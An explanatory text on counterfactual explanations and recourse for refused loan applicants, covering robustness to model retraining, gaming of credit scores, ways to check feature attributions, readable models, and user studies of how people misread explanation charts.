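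Realistic counterfactuals tend to be farther from the original input. In *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), a benchmark that includes data on home-equity credit, the nearest suitable real case was about twice as far from the input as the counterfactual found by Wachter and colleagues' search.

Applicants also need changes they can make. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) turns such requirements into rules that a search can enforce.

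| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| The input cannot change | Age |
| The input can change in only one direction | Having made a recent payment |
| The input must be a whole number | Late payments |
| Only one option can apply | Owning, renting or other housing |
| One input requires another | A savings balance requires a savings account |
| One input moves another | Two more years of account history make the person two years older |

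### People with nothing to change

These rules sometimes leave an applicant no way to get approved. Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with a small table of past loans, in which most people under 60 with large savings repaid, while most people over 60 defaulted regardless of their savings. The most accurate model approves only people under 60 with large savings, so it rejects applicants over 60 no matter how much they save.

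They then trained three kinds of model on home-equity credit data and checked every permitted change for each person the models refused.

| Model | One input is enough | Two or more needed | No change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| Boosted trees | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |

The shares vary greatly between data sets. On another, only 0.2 percent of the people refused by a random forest had no possible change that would have reversed the decision. All these figures are optimistic, because the rules covered only indisputable limits such as age, and not whether someone could afford to pay off a loan.

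Lenders often explain refusals by listing the inputs with the largest attributions. For the logistic regression, 41 percent of refused people had at least one input that could have reversed the decision if it alone had changed. Lists based on SHAP included one for only 22.7 percent of refused people, and lists based on LIME for only 7.3 percent.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by responsiveness, the share of an input's permitted changes that would lead to approval. If our applicant's utilisation can be any whole number from 0 to 100, 11 of the 100 other values would lead to approval, so its responsiveness is 0.11. The responsiveness of missed payments is zero.

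Even naming a responsive input may not tell an applicant how to change it. One applicant in the 2024 study was using 99 percent of the available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66 percent but not at 55. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues called it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward lower income. The 2024 models were built for research, but they were trained on ordinary credit data with a popular method. A lender can prevent such results by requiring the score to move in only one direction as an input rises.

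Checking every change is impossible when inputs are continuous. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, instead sample permitted changes at random and run the model on each. If none of 299 sampled changes leads to approval, the analyst can conclude that fewer than 1 percent of all permitted changes would, with at most a 5 percent risk of error. A change could still work if approval depends on a very narrow range of values. The result also covers only the person tested. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) checks whole regions of possible applicants, and finds that person-by-person checks can miss groups who have no way to get approved.

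The opposite guarantee, that everyone has a way to get approved, also needs careful interpretation. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a class of models when every input is unbounded and at least one can change, but notes that loose limits allow unrealistic changes. Similarly, our loan formula approves anyone with a high enough income, but that is of little use to someone who earns 40 and needs 100.

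### When one change causes another

The search treats inputs as if each could change alone. In life, a higher income may lead to higher spending. Recourse methods therefore describe an action and let everything that depends on it change too:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Here a is the action, do(a) means that the person carries it out, and t is the required probability of success.

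Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant's income exceeds their spending by 0.5. If their spending stays the same, a raise of 0.5 is enough. If they spend half of any extra income, the raise must be 1, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that side effects can also help. Suppose our applicant would use part of any raise to pay down credit cards, so that utilisation falls by half a point for each extra thousand of income. Each extra thousand then adds 1.75 points to the score instead of 1, and the applicant needs an income of about 74 thousand instead of 100 thousand.

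Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causes because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and because people also use counterfactuals to find errors in their data. Correcting an error does not change the other inputs. If the missed payment on our applicant's file belongs to someone else, the lender can delete it. The counterfactuals show that this correction would not be enough, since utilisation would still have to fall to 30 or income rise to 60.

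Data alone often can't show which input affects which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom savings might reduce debt, or debt might prevent saving. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but the easiest action under one fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes a little more effort and works either way.

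Such a safe action doesn't always exist. In a simulation with 20 variables, Li and colleagues first required an action to work under every plausible causal structure. They found one for 341 of 1,000 people, and it actually worked for 251. When they let actions fail under some structures, 436 people got a recommendation but only 184 succeeded. A lender that counted only recommendations would see an increase and miss the fall in the success rate from 74 to 42 percent. The rate probably fell because the looser rule also allowed easier but riskier actions for people who already had a safe one.

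Some uncertainty remains even when the causes are known, because a second application happens at a different time. Plečko and colleagues compare reapplying to resitting an exam. A student who attends extra teaching may do better, but may also have slept badly before the second attempt. Ability stays much the same while sleep and stress vary, so past results help predict the next one but don't determine it.

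### Inputs are not actions

Telling an applicant to lower their utilisation to 10 percent doesn't specify how to do it. Suppose the refused applicant owes 5,000 on cards with a total limit of 10,000. Paying off 4,000 would work, and so would getting the total limit raised to 50,000. But a reasonable attempt can also increase utilisation. If the applicant pays off 1,000 and then closes a card with a limit of 4,000, they owe 4,000 against a limit of 6,000, and utilisation rises from 50 to 67 percent.

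Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with a lending model that uses income and length of employment. Changing jobs may raise an applicant's income but resets their length of employment, so the lender may refuse again. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the explanation suggests may be enough. An applicant whose explanation lists only income gets no warning against changing jobs. The advice should therefore include what must stay the same as well as what must change.

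They also note that approved loans can have different interest rates. An applicant who wants a low rate learns little from being told what change would get them an expensive loan, and might not know that a cheaper one was possible. A lender could even choose to explain how to get the loan that earns it the most.

A list of several different changes lets applicants choose. A person with savings might pay off the cards, while someone expecting a promotion might wait. If the missed payment will soon drop off the applicant's file, lowering utilisation to 30 by then is enough. There are endless mixtures of changes, such as an income of 70 with a utilisation of 30, so the search should penalise near-duplicates. But each answer reveals another point on the boundary between approval and refusal, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers would reveal the model, which many firms want to keep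 secret. To tailor one answer instead, the lender would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would reduce the applicant's privacy.

### Advice that lapses when the model changes

An applicant may need months to pay off debt, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. A change that would only just have reached the threshold may then fall short. Suppose the new model deducts 35 points for a missed payment instead of 30. An applicant who has lowered utilisation to 10 now scores 635, and the lender refuses again. Someone whose missed payment has dropped off the file and whose utilisation is 30 still scores 640 and gets the loan.

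Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals still work after such changes. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four data sets, then tested each one on 200 altered versions of its network. The eight kinds of alteration included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different network structure and small random shifts in the weights. The table shows the average share of altered networks that still gave the desired outcome.

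| Method | Survival, credit data | Distance, credit data | Survival, breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| Nearest real case | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
| APΔS, which allows for small shifts in the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| BetaRCE, which checks against retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RobX, which moves towards stable training cases | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |

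The survival rate was only 52 percent, even though none of the eight kinds of alteration changed more than 5 percent of ordinary predictions on average. This is probably because the basic search stops right at the boundary between outcomes, where a slight shift can reverse the result. RobX avoids this by moving to a point where the model also gives similar cases the desired outcome, but the applicant then has to change about twice as much.

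The formal guarantee for APΔS covers only small shifts in the model's weights. On the breast cancer data, its counterfactuals remained valid under 94 percent of those shifts but only 11 percent of retrainings from new starting weights. It did much better on the credit data, probably because Kostrzewa and Zięba calibrated it there to allow for shifts about six times as large. A robustness figure is therefore of little use to a lender unless it covers the kind of update the lender makes. The benchmark also did not account for whether people could make the suggested changes, so its distances may understate the difficulty of making them.

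BetaRCE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), offers a guarantee that is closer to practice. Its benchmark used 32 models trained on resampled data, with the aim of showing with 95 percent confidence that a change would survive at least 90 percent of retrainings. If the true survival rate were only 90 percent, the change would survive in all 32 models with probability 0.9³², or about 3 percent. Survival in all 32 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is higher, provided that future retraining resembles the retraining in the test. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also uses a group of models, and the analyst sets the average probability of the desired outcome that the group must reach. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model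 Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires both a confident prediction and little variation in it.

A simpler precaution is to aim above the threshold. Our applicant would need a utilisation of about 3 to score 650 instead of 640. A utilisation of zero gives only 655, so the applicant would have to change something else as well to get a margin of more than 15 points.

The lender can also remove the risk by honoring the counterfactual it gave. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. The lender then bears the cost of outdated advice, so it would probably want to put an expiry date on each offer.

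### Raising the score without lowering the risk

A promise to approve applicants who follow the advice costs the lender money if the advice raises their scores without making them more likely to repay. Raising the card limit or borrowing from a relative to pay off the cards wins approval without reducing what the applicant owes. Researchers call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which changes the real outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) connects gaming to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. As gaming makes the model less accurate, the lender has to redesign it, and earlier advice stops working.

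Advice can thus stop working because people follow it, even if nothing else changes. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that screens software engineers by their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills, so it helps make an applicant qualified. GitHub activity results from being qualified, and software can fake it. If the firm tells rejected applicants to post more code, many will do so, activity will stop indicating skill, and the retrained model will give it no weight.

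Their remedy is to change the condition in the recourse formula from a high probability of approval to a high probability of being qualified:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

For a lender, "qualified" would mean able to repay. König and colleagues compared the two conditions on college admissions data, using a model fitted to real students to simulate how applicants would respond. After they retrained the predictor on data that included applicants who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate for those applicants fell by nearly 80 percent if the advice had aimed only at approval, and did not change if it had aimed at qualification. The researchers made gaming the predictor easier than improving in every simulation, so the drop shows how severe the problem can be but does not estimate its usual size.

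Advising people to make real improvements doesn't always prevent the problem. In another of König and colleagues' examples, 55 percent of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the firm accepts anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and they tend to be less able to work independently, which the firm can't observe. If they all get degrees, only about 18 percent become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share among degree holders with GitHub activity falls to about 43 percent, and the new model rejects the whole group, including those who followed the advice. The firm could prevent this by not using GitHub activity, but its predictions might be much less accurate.

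## Checking an explanation before relying on it

An analyst can test a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes and running the model again. No single test can check a ranking or an attribution this way, so the analyst has to look for problems in several places.

| Check | Sign of failure | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new random draws | The leading inputs or their signs change | Use more draws, or report a range |
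| Compare methods | Results differ although the settings match | Report the disagreement |
| Refit equally accurate models | The reasons change with the model | Limit the claims to the model in use |
| Plant an input with a known effect | The method misses it, or ranks noise above real inputs | Change the method or its settings |
| Delete the top-ranked inputs | The output moves no more than after random deletions | Discard the ranking |
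| Look for leaks and shortcuts | An input contains the answer, or should not matter | Remove it and retrain |

### Rerunning the calculation

The easiest check is to rerun the explanation with a different random seed, the number software uses to generate its random draws, while keeping the model, case and reference group the same. In the loan example, an attribution based on a single random order would show utilisation and missed payments tied at −30 half the time. With ten orders, they would tie in only about one run in 1,000, because all ten orders would have to change missed payments before utilisation. If the leading reason changes between runs, the analyst should add draws until it stops changing.

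The analyst should then draw a new reference group. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that an input that matters under one reference value can look irrelevant under another. Drawing more groups won't fix this, so the analyst has to choose a reference group that suits the question and name it in the explanation.

Very similar cases should also get similar explanations. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues slightly alter a case's inputs, explain each altered copy, and record the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the inputs. They found that attributions were steadier where cases with different outcomes were well separated than where they were mixed. In the mixed regions the nearest counterfactual was usually closer, so they recommend giving a counterfactual there instead of an attribution. For a lender,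 those regions include many borderline applicants, who have good reason to ask for an explanation.

Finally, the analyst can repeat the training. Giesecke and colleagues did this ten times with new data in their 19-input simulation. Most of the relevant inputs kept the same rank in all ten runs when the outcome was a number, whichever measure was used. The ranks varied more when the outcome was yes or no, and LOCO ranked one input anywhere from sixth to eleventh out of 12. An analyst who sees such a spread should report the range, because a single run would not show it.

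### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

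Even a reversed sign need not be an error. The table shows four ways to describe the refused applicant's score of 580.

| | Slope | Slope × value | Slope × difference from reference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | +40 | −10 | −10 |
| Utilisation | −1.5 | −75 | −30 | −25 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −40 | −40 | −35 |

Income has a positive slope because earning more would raise the score, but its Shapley value is negative because the applicant earns less than the reference applicant. All 12 numbers are correct, even though utilisation ranks first in the second column and missed payments rank first in the others.

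Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants. Plain slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of a case, and slope × value agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair, which is unsurprising because the pairs measure different things.

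Rankings over many cases can differ just as much. The table gives median ranks from Giesecke and colleagues' simulation with a numerical outcome.

| Input | Part of the formula | AICO | LOCO | Permutation importance | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x9 | 5 × a yes-or-no input | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| x6 | 6 × an input correlated with x1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| x10 | 3 × a count | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
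| x12 | 5 × an input with some extreme values | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x11 | 4 × an input with some extreme values | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The measures disagree most about x9. Rerunning them would not resolve the disagreement, because each measure gave x9 the same rank in all ten repetitions.

AICO ranks x9 above x12, while permutation importance ranks x12 above x9, partly because AICO flips yes-or-no inputs and partly because it uses the median. In an accurate model, flipping x9 raises the squared error by about 25, in both the mean and the median. Masking x12, which has the same coefficient, raises it by about 42 on average, but the median increase is only about 13 because a few extreme values account for much of the average. If AICO used averages, it would rank x12 above x9. Permutation importance does use averages, and shuffling leaves x9 unchanged in about half of the cases, which lowers its score.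 Hooker and Mentch's formula for linear effects gives a permutation importance of 2 × 25 × 0.25 = 12.5 for x9 and about 83 for x12.

None of these ranks is an error. AICO is useful for learning how much a wrong yes or no would typically harm a prediction, and LOCO is useful for deciding which column to stop buying. LOCO ranks x6 only fifth, although x6 has the largest coefficient, because x1 carries much of the same information.

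*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods, proposes a procedure for investigating such conflicts between attributions:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the case into the same inputs.
2. Compare their reference values and how they fill in missing inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with many more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

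People often choose between conflicting explanations by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and slope × value in 7 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third said that one explanation matched intuition better. Relying on intuition is dangerous because someone who always picks the explanation they expect will never discover that a model relies on something unexpected.

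The paper also reports that 86 percent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Agreement between explanation methods is only weak evidence that they are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree, so two methods may agree because the developer trained the model to make them agree. They may also agree because they share a flaw, such as relying on the model's predictions for inputs that could not occur.

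### Refitting equally accurate models

A lender could often have chosen another model that was just as accurate. Researchers call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. If the reasons for a decision differ across the set, they depend partly on the lender's choice of model.

Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP explanations from pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons, which covered 24 data sets, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. The explanations mostly agreed when both models were from the same family, such as two kinds of tree model, but agreed much less when one was a tree model and the other was linear. In one example, both kinds of model rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the tree model and age for the linear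 model.

Interactions between inputs are one reason a linear model and a tree model can differ. A linear model has to deduct the same amount for each point of utilisation whether or not the applicant has missed a payment, while a tree model can deduct more after a missed payment. Thackshanaramana B argues that more data will not remove this difference if the real relationship contains an interaction.

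The study matched models on their yes-or-no predictions, so it probably overstates how alike the paired models were. Two models could score the same applicant at 580 and 630 and both predict a refusal, but the gaps to explain would differ. If two models gave the same score for every possible applicant, their SHAP values, computed with independent draws and the same reference group, would be identical whatever their internal structure.

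To run this check, the analyst trains several kinds of model, keeps those whose test loss is close to the best, and explains each one's output on the same cases. Laberge and colleagues, cited by Thackshanaramana B, suggest reporting only the parts of the input ranking on which these models agree. If every model ranks utilisation above income but they disagree about where missed payments belong, the analyst reports only that utilisation ranks above income. Donnelly and colleagues proposed a more extensive check in 2023, the Rashomon importance distribution. To compute it, the analyst resamples the data many times, finds the near-best models for each sample, and shows the full spread of an input's importance across them.

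If the reasons change from one model to another, how to use them depends on who is asking. A refused loan applicant is entitled to the reasons that determined the refusal, even if another model would have produced different ones. But a manager who wants to learn what drives default should not draw conclusions from a reason found in only one model.

### Planting an input with a known effect

Real data don't come with a list of the correct reasons for a model's output, but an analyst can add inputs that are known to be irrelevant. The simplest way is to add several columns of random numbers, retrain the model and compute the importance scores again. Real inputs that rank no higher than the random columns have not been shown to matter. Several columns are needed because a single one may rank high or low by luck. This check would expose the bias of built-in tree scores towards inputs with many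 distinct values.

The analyst can test whether a method misses real effects by keeping the real inputs and generating an artificial outcome from a chosen formula, such as the loan score plus noise. The formula should include an interaction and a curved effect, because a method that handles linear effects may miss these. The analyst should also check that the model learned the planted effects, because an explanation is right to leave out any that the model did not learn.

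The most revealing test is to add a useless input that is correlated with a useful one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.6, of which only one affected the outcome. SAGE, a method that uses Shapley's rule to divide a model's predictive performance among its inputs, still gave the useless input some importance. Alone, the useless input predicts 0.6² = 36 percent as much as the useful one, and it adds nothing once the useful one is known. Shapley's rule averages these two contributions, so the useless input should get 18 percent of the total importance.

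That result is a failure if the analyst wants to find inputs with information of their own, but not if the analyst wants to credit every input that could help with prediction. The analyst should therefore write down the expected answer before running the test. Giesecke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AICO. It worked well until the correlation between a real and a useless input came close to 1, when it flagged the useless one more and more often. By then the network could no longer distinguish the two inputs, so AICO may have been describing the network correctly.

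In a related check, the analyst replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and explains the same case again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this check as necessary but not sufficient, because a poor method can pass it.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

If an attribution is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output quickly. The analyst removes them one at a time, records the output after each step, and compares the results with those from removing inputs in random order.

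The result depends on what replaces the deleted value. Suppose the analyst uses the reference applicant's values. Deleting the missed payment then raises the refused applicant's score from 580 to 620, while deleting utilisation raises it only to 610. This supports the Shapley ranking, which puts missed payments first. If the analyst instead sets deleted inputs to zero, deleting the missed payment still adds 40 points, but deleting utilisation adds 75. This supports the ranking by slope × value, which puts utilisation first. Each ranking does better when the test uses the same replacement value as the method that produced the ranking, so a vendor could make either method look more faithful by choosing that value.

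Deletion, like shuffling, creates unusual cases that force the model to extrapolate. An image with its most important pixels blacked out looks like nothing in the training data, and the model may fail on it for that reason alone. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sara Hooker and colleagues showed that this can account for all of an attribution's apparent faithfulness. Their alternative, remove and retrain, deletes the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. This takes far more computation, and it no longer tests the original model. If utilisation is stored in two columns and the original model uses only one, an attribution that ranks that column first is correct, but deleting the column does not reduce accuracy because the retrained model can use the other.

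The retraining test may also fail to distinguish between the attribution methods. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared a new method with SHAP, LIME and two others on data about personal income and credit-card default. The scores were close, and no method dominated. Faithfulness tests can also contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one test often ranked last on another. An analyst who reports a faithfulness score should therefore report several, including the unfavourable ones.

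### Leaked answers and accidental shortcuts

An accurate explanation can reveal that a model is useless. Suppose a model that predicts loan defaults uses recovery fees, which the lender charges only after a borrower has defaulted. The model will look extremely accurate on past loans but will fail on new applicants, who have no such fees yet. Inputs that leak the answer in this way tend to dominate an importance ranking, so the analyst should look most closely at the top few and find out when each value enters the records. If a value is recorded after the lending decision, the analyst has to remove that input and retrain the model.

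Shortcuts are harder to spot because their values are available when the model makes its prediction. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, cites a model trained to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner type helps the model predict fractures in past data but has nothing to do with bones.

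Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal such shortcuts to someone who does not suspect them. They trained image models on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one category. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to other images. They classed a model as faulty if it then switched to the shortcut's category more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

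They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds. The table shows the median ratings for faulty models, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
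| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people may still use a faulty model that they rate as neutral. Only participants who knew what to look for and had scores for named concepts, such as the striped pattern, rejected the faulty models.

Attribution maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers added a tag to an image and explained a model that correctly ignored tags, the maps still highlighted the tag. Guided backpropagation, a method based on modified gradients, was best at highlighting the tag in faulty models but among the worst for false alarms, possibly because it highlights anything conspicuous.

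*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more hopeful case that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because for three of their four attribution methods, maps from faulty and sound models showed only weak similarity, even on images without the tag. But an analyst with only one model has no sound model to compare it with.

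The experiments used only images. In a table, the column names make some shortcuts easier to recognise, as with the header words that LIME exposed in the newsgroup classifier. An analyst who suspects a shortcut in either kind of data can test it without an explanation method, by adding the tag or changing the column, running the model again and counting how many outcomes change. Thinking of the shortcut is harder, so it helps to ask the people who collected the data how the cases in each category came to differ.

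### Models simple enough to read

All these checks depend on the model's owner being honest. An owner can make explanations misleading, so an auditor also needs other evidence, such as the model's decisions on real cases.

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that firms should use models people can read directly, such as short rule lists or point scores, instead of relying on explanations of complicated ones. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be just as complicated. Rudin also disputes the claim that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful columns. If many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple.

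Krishna and colleagues hold the common opposing view, that complex models often achieve higher accuracy, but their own results on tables support Rudin.

| Model | Accuracy, defendants | Accuracy, German loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, ties for first on one data set and comes within a point of first on the other. The loan data had only 200 test cases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Both data sets are small, and a lender with millions of records might gain more from a complex model. For photographs or free text, the case for readable models is much weaker, because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

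Rudin's argument about faithfulness also applies less well to explanations that are incomplete but true. For example, "Your neighbour got the loan and had a lower utilisation" is true of the loan model, although it describes very little of it.

Even a readable model does not settle every question about reasons. The loan formula fits on one line, but the leading reason for the refusal still depends on the reference applicant, the foil and how the interaction is divided. A reader can check any of these answers by hand, but people do not always do this well. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

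For a decision based on a dozen well-understood columns, a firm should therefore build a readable model first and use a complicated one only if the improvement justifies the added cost. Suppose a lender's complicated model would prevent 30 more defaults a year than the readable one, at an average loss of 4,000 each. It would save an extra 120,000 a year, which the lender can compare with the cost of checking and defending the model's explanations.

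## Whether explanations help the people who use them

A lender that pays to check and defend its explanations will want to know whether they help anyone. Researchers have measured four main kinds of benefit, and an explanation can provide one without the others.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ask for ratings or preferences | The applicant finds the refusal letter satisfying |
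| Understanding | Ask questions with known answers | The applicant knows whether a higher income would raise the score |
| Better decisions | Compare accuracy with and without help | A loan officer overrules the model when it is wrong |
| Learning | Take the help away and test again | The officer judges later applications better alone |

Many participants in these studies are crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. They are cheap to recruit in large numbers, but they lose nothing if they approve a bad loan.

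### Misreading importance charts

After their nine interviews, Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 316 crowdworkers. The scenario was an application for a higher credit-card limit, scored by a neural network with six inputs. About half the participants saw a SHAP bar chart for each applicant, and the others saw curves showing how the prediction changes with each input.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The bar chart contained the answers to four of them, such as which two inputs had the biggest effect. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Those six included whether a higher value of an input would raise the score, and whether an input was the most important for all applicants.

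Some participants had practised beforehand with a chatbot. One version told them when an explanation did not contain what they wanted to know, and the other also showed them an explanation that did. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

| Share of correct answers | Bar chart, answerable | Bar chart, unanswerable | Curve, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
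| Chatbot that stated the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave the right explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without help, people who saw the bar chart recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions that could not be answered from it. For example, someone who sees the refused applicant's income bar of −10 could wrongly conclude that earning more would lower the score.

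The chatbots improved accuracy even on the answerable questions, so they did not simply teach people to answer "cannot tell". But participants with a chatbot spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. Participants' ratings would not have revealed the problem. People found the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, and those who were told only about the bar chart's limits rated the chart as less detailed than those who were told nothing. A firm that relied on satisfaction scores might therefore remove a useful warning.

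The sign of a bar also depends on which outcome the chart explains. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under EU data protection law, used two SHAP charts for the same refused applicant. The chart for "good credit" started at an average of 0.7 and ended at 0.32, while the chart for "bad credit" started at 0.3 and ended at 0.68. Each input has opposite signs in the two charts, so a reader who overlooks the label will misread the direction of every input's effect.

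Technical training does not prevent misuse. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17 percent less accurate about the data and the model. A neat chart may make people feel they can stop looking. Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

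*Interpreting Interpretability* (Jude, 2020), a student's summary of an earlier study by Kaur and others, reports a similar finding. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including the SHAP software, and also ran a survey. They found that data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Experience may make a difference. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts. That is a reason to have an experienced colleague review a novice's reading of a chart, although caution doesn't guarantee accuracy.

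### Explaining a bad sales forecast

Most explanation methods treat good and bad predictions alike, but people are especially likely to ask about the bad ones. For *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2020), Lucic, Haned and de Rijke worked with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer that was considering a more complex model for forecasting each store's sales. Earlier research had found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often go back to a human forecaster, even after watching the algorithm do better overall.

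Lists of important inputs did not help to explain the mistakes. When the researchers used LIME to pick the top five inputs for each forecast, advertising costs accounted for 18.8 percent of the picks among forecasts with large errors and 18.7 percent among the rest. They therefore developed a method that compares a bad forecast with a reasonable one:

1. Find the lower and upper quartiles of all the errors, and call an error large if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the gap between them. With quartiles of 20,000 and 60,000, the cut-off is 60,000 + 1.5 × 40,000 = 120,000.
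2. Use LIME to pick the five inputs that matter most to the bad forecast.
3. Replace one of these inputs with a random value from its usual range, run the model again, and repeat this 10,000 times for each input.
4. Keep the altered cases whose forecasts come close enough to the actual sales.
5. From these cases, report a "reasonable range" for each input (the mean plus or minus one standard deviation) and whether the forecast tends to rise or fall with it.

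In one example, a store spent 18,161 on advertising, while the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322. It had 226 staff, and the reasonable range was 95 to 153. The method needs the actual sales, so it can explain an error only once those are known.

Lucic and colleagues tested the explanations on 75 people. Just over half worked for the retailer, in jobs from data science to senior management, and the rest came from the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations correctly judged whether a forecast would have a large error 84 percent of the time, and 75 percent answered correctly when asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast. The 31 people in the control group saw no explanations and were not asked these questions, so the 84 percent can only be compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

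When both groups were asked about their attitudes, people who had seen explanations agreed more strongly than the control group that they understood why the model makes large errors. But the groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the model, their support for using it, or their belief that its forecasts were mostly reasonable. With 75 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Among those who saw explanations, the university researchers were more likely than the retailer's staff to trust the model and want to use it. Most of the staff were neutral about trusting it, so a test on researchers alone would have overstated support for the model.

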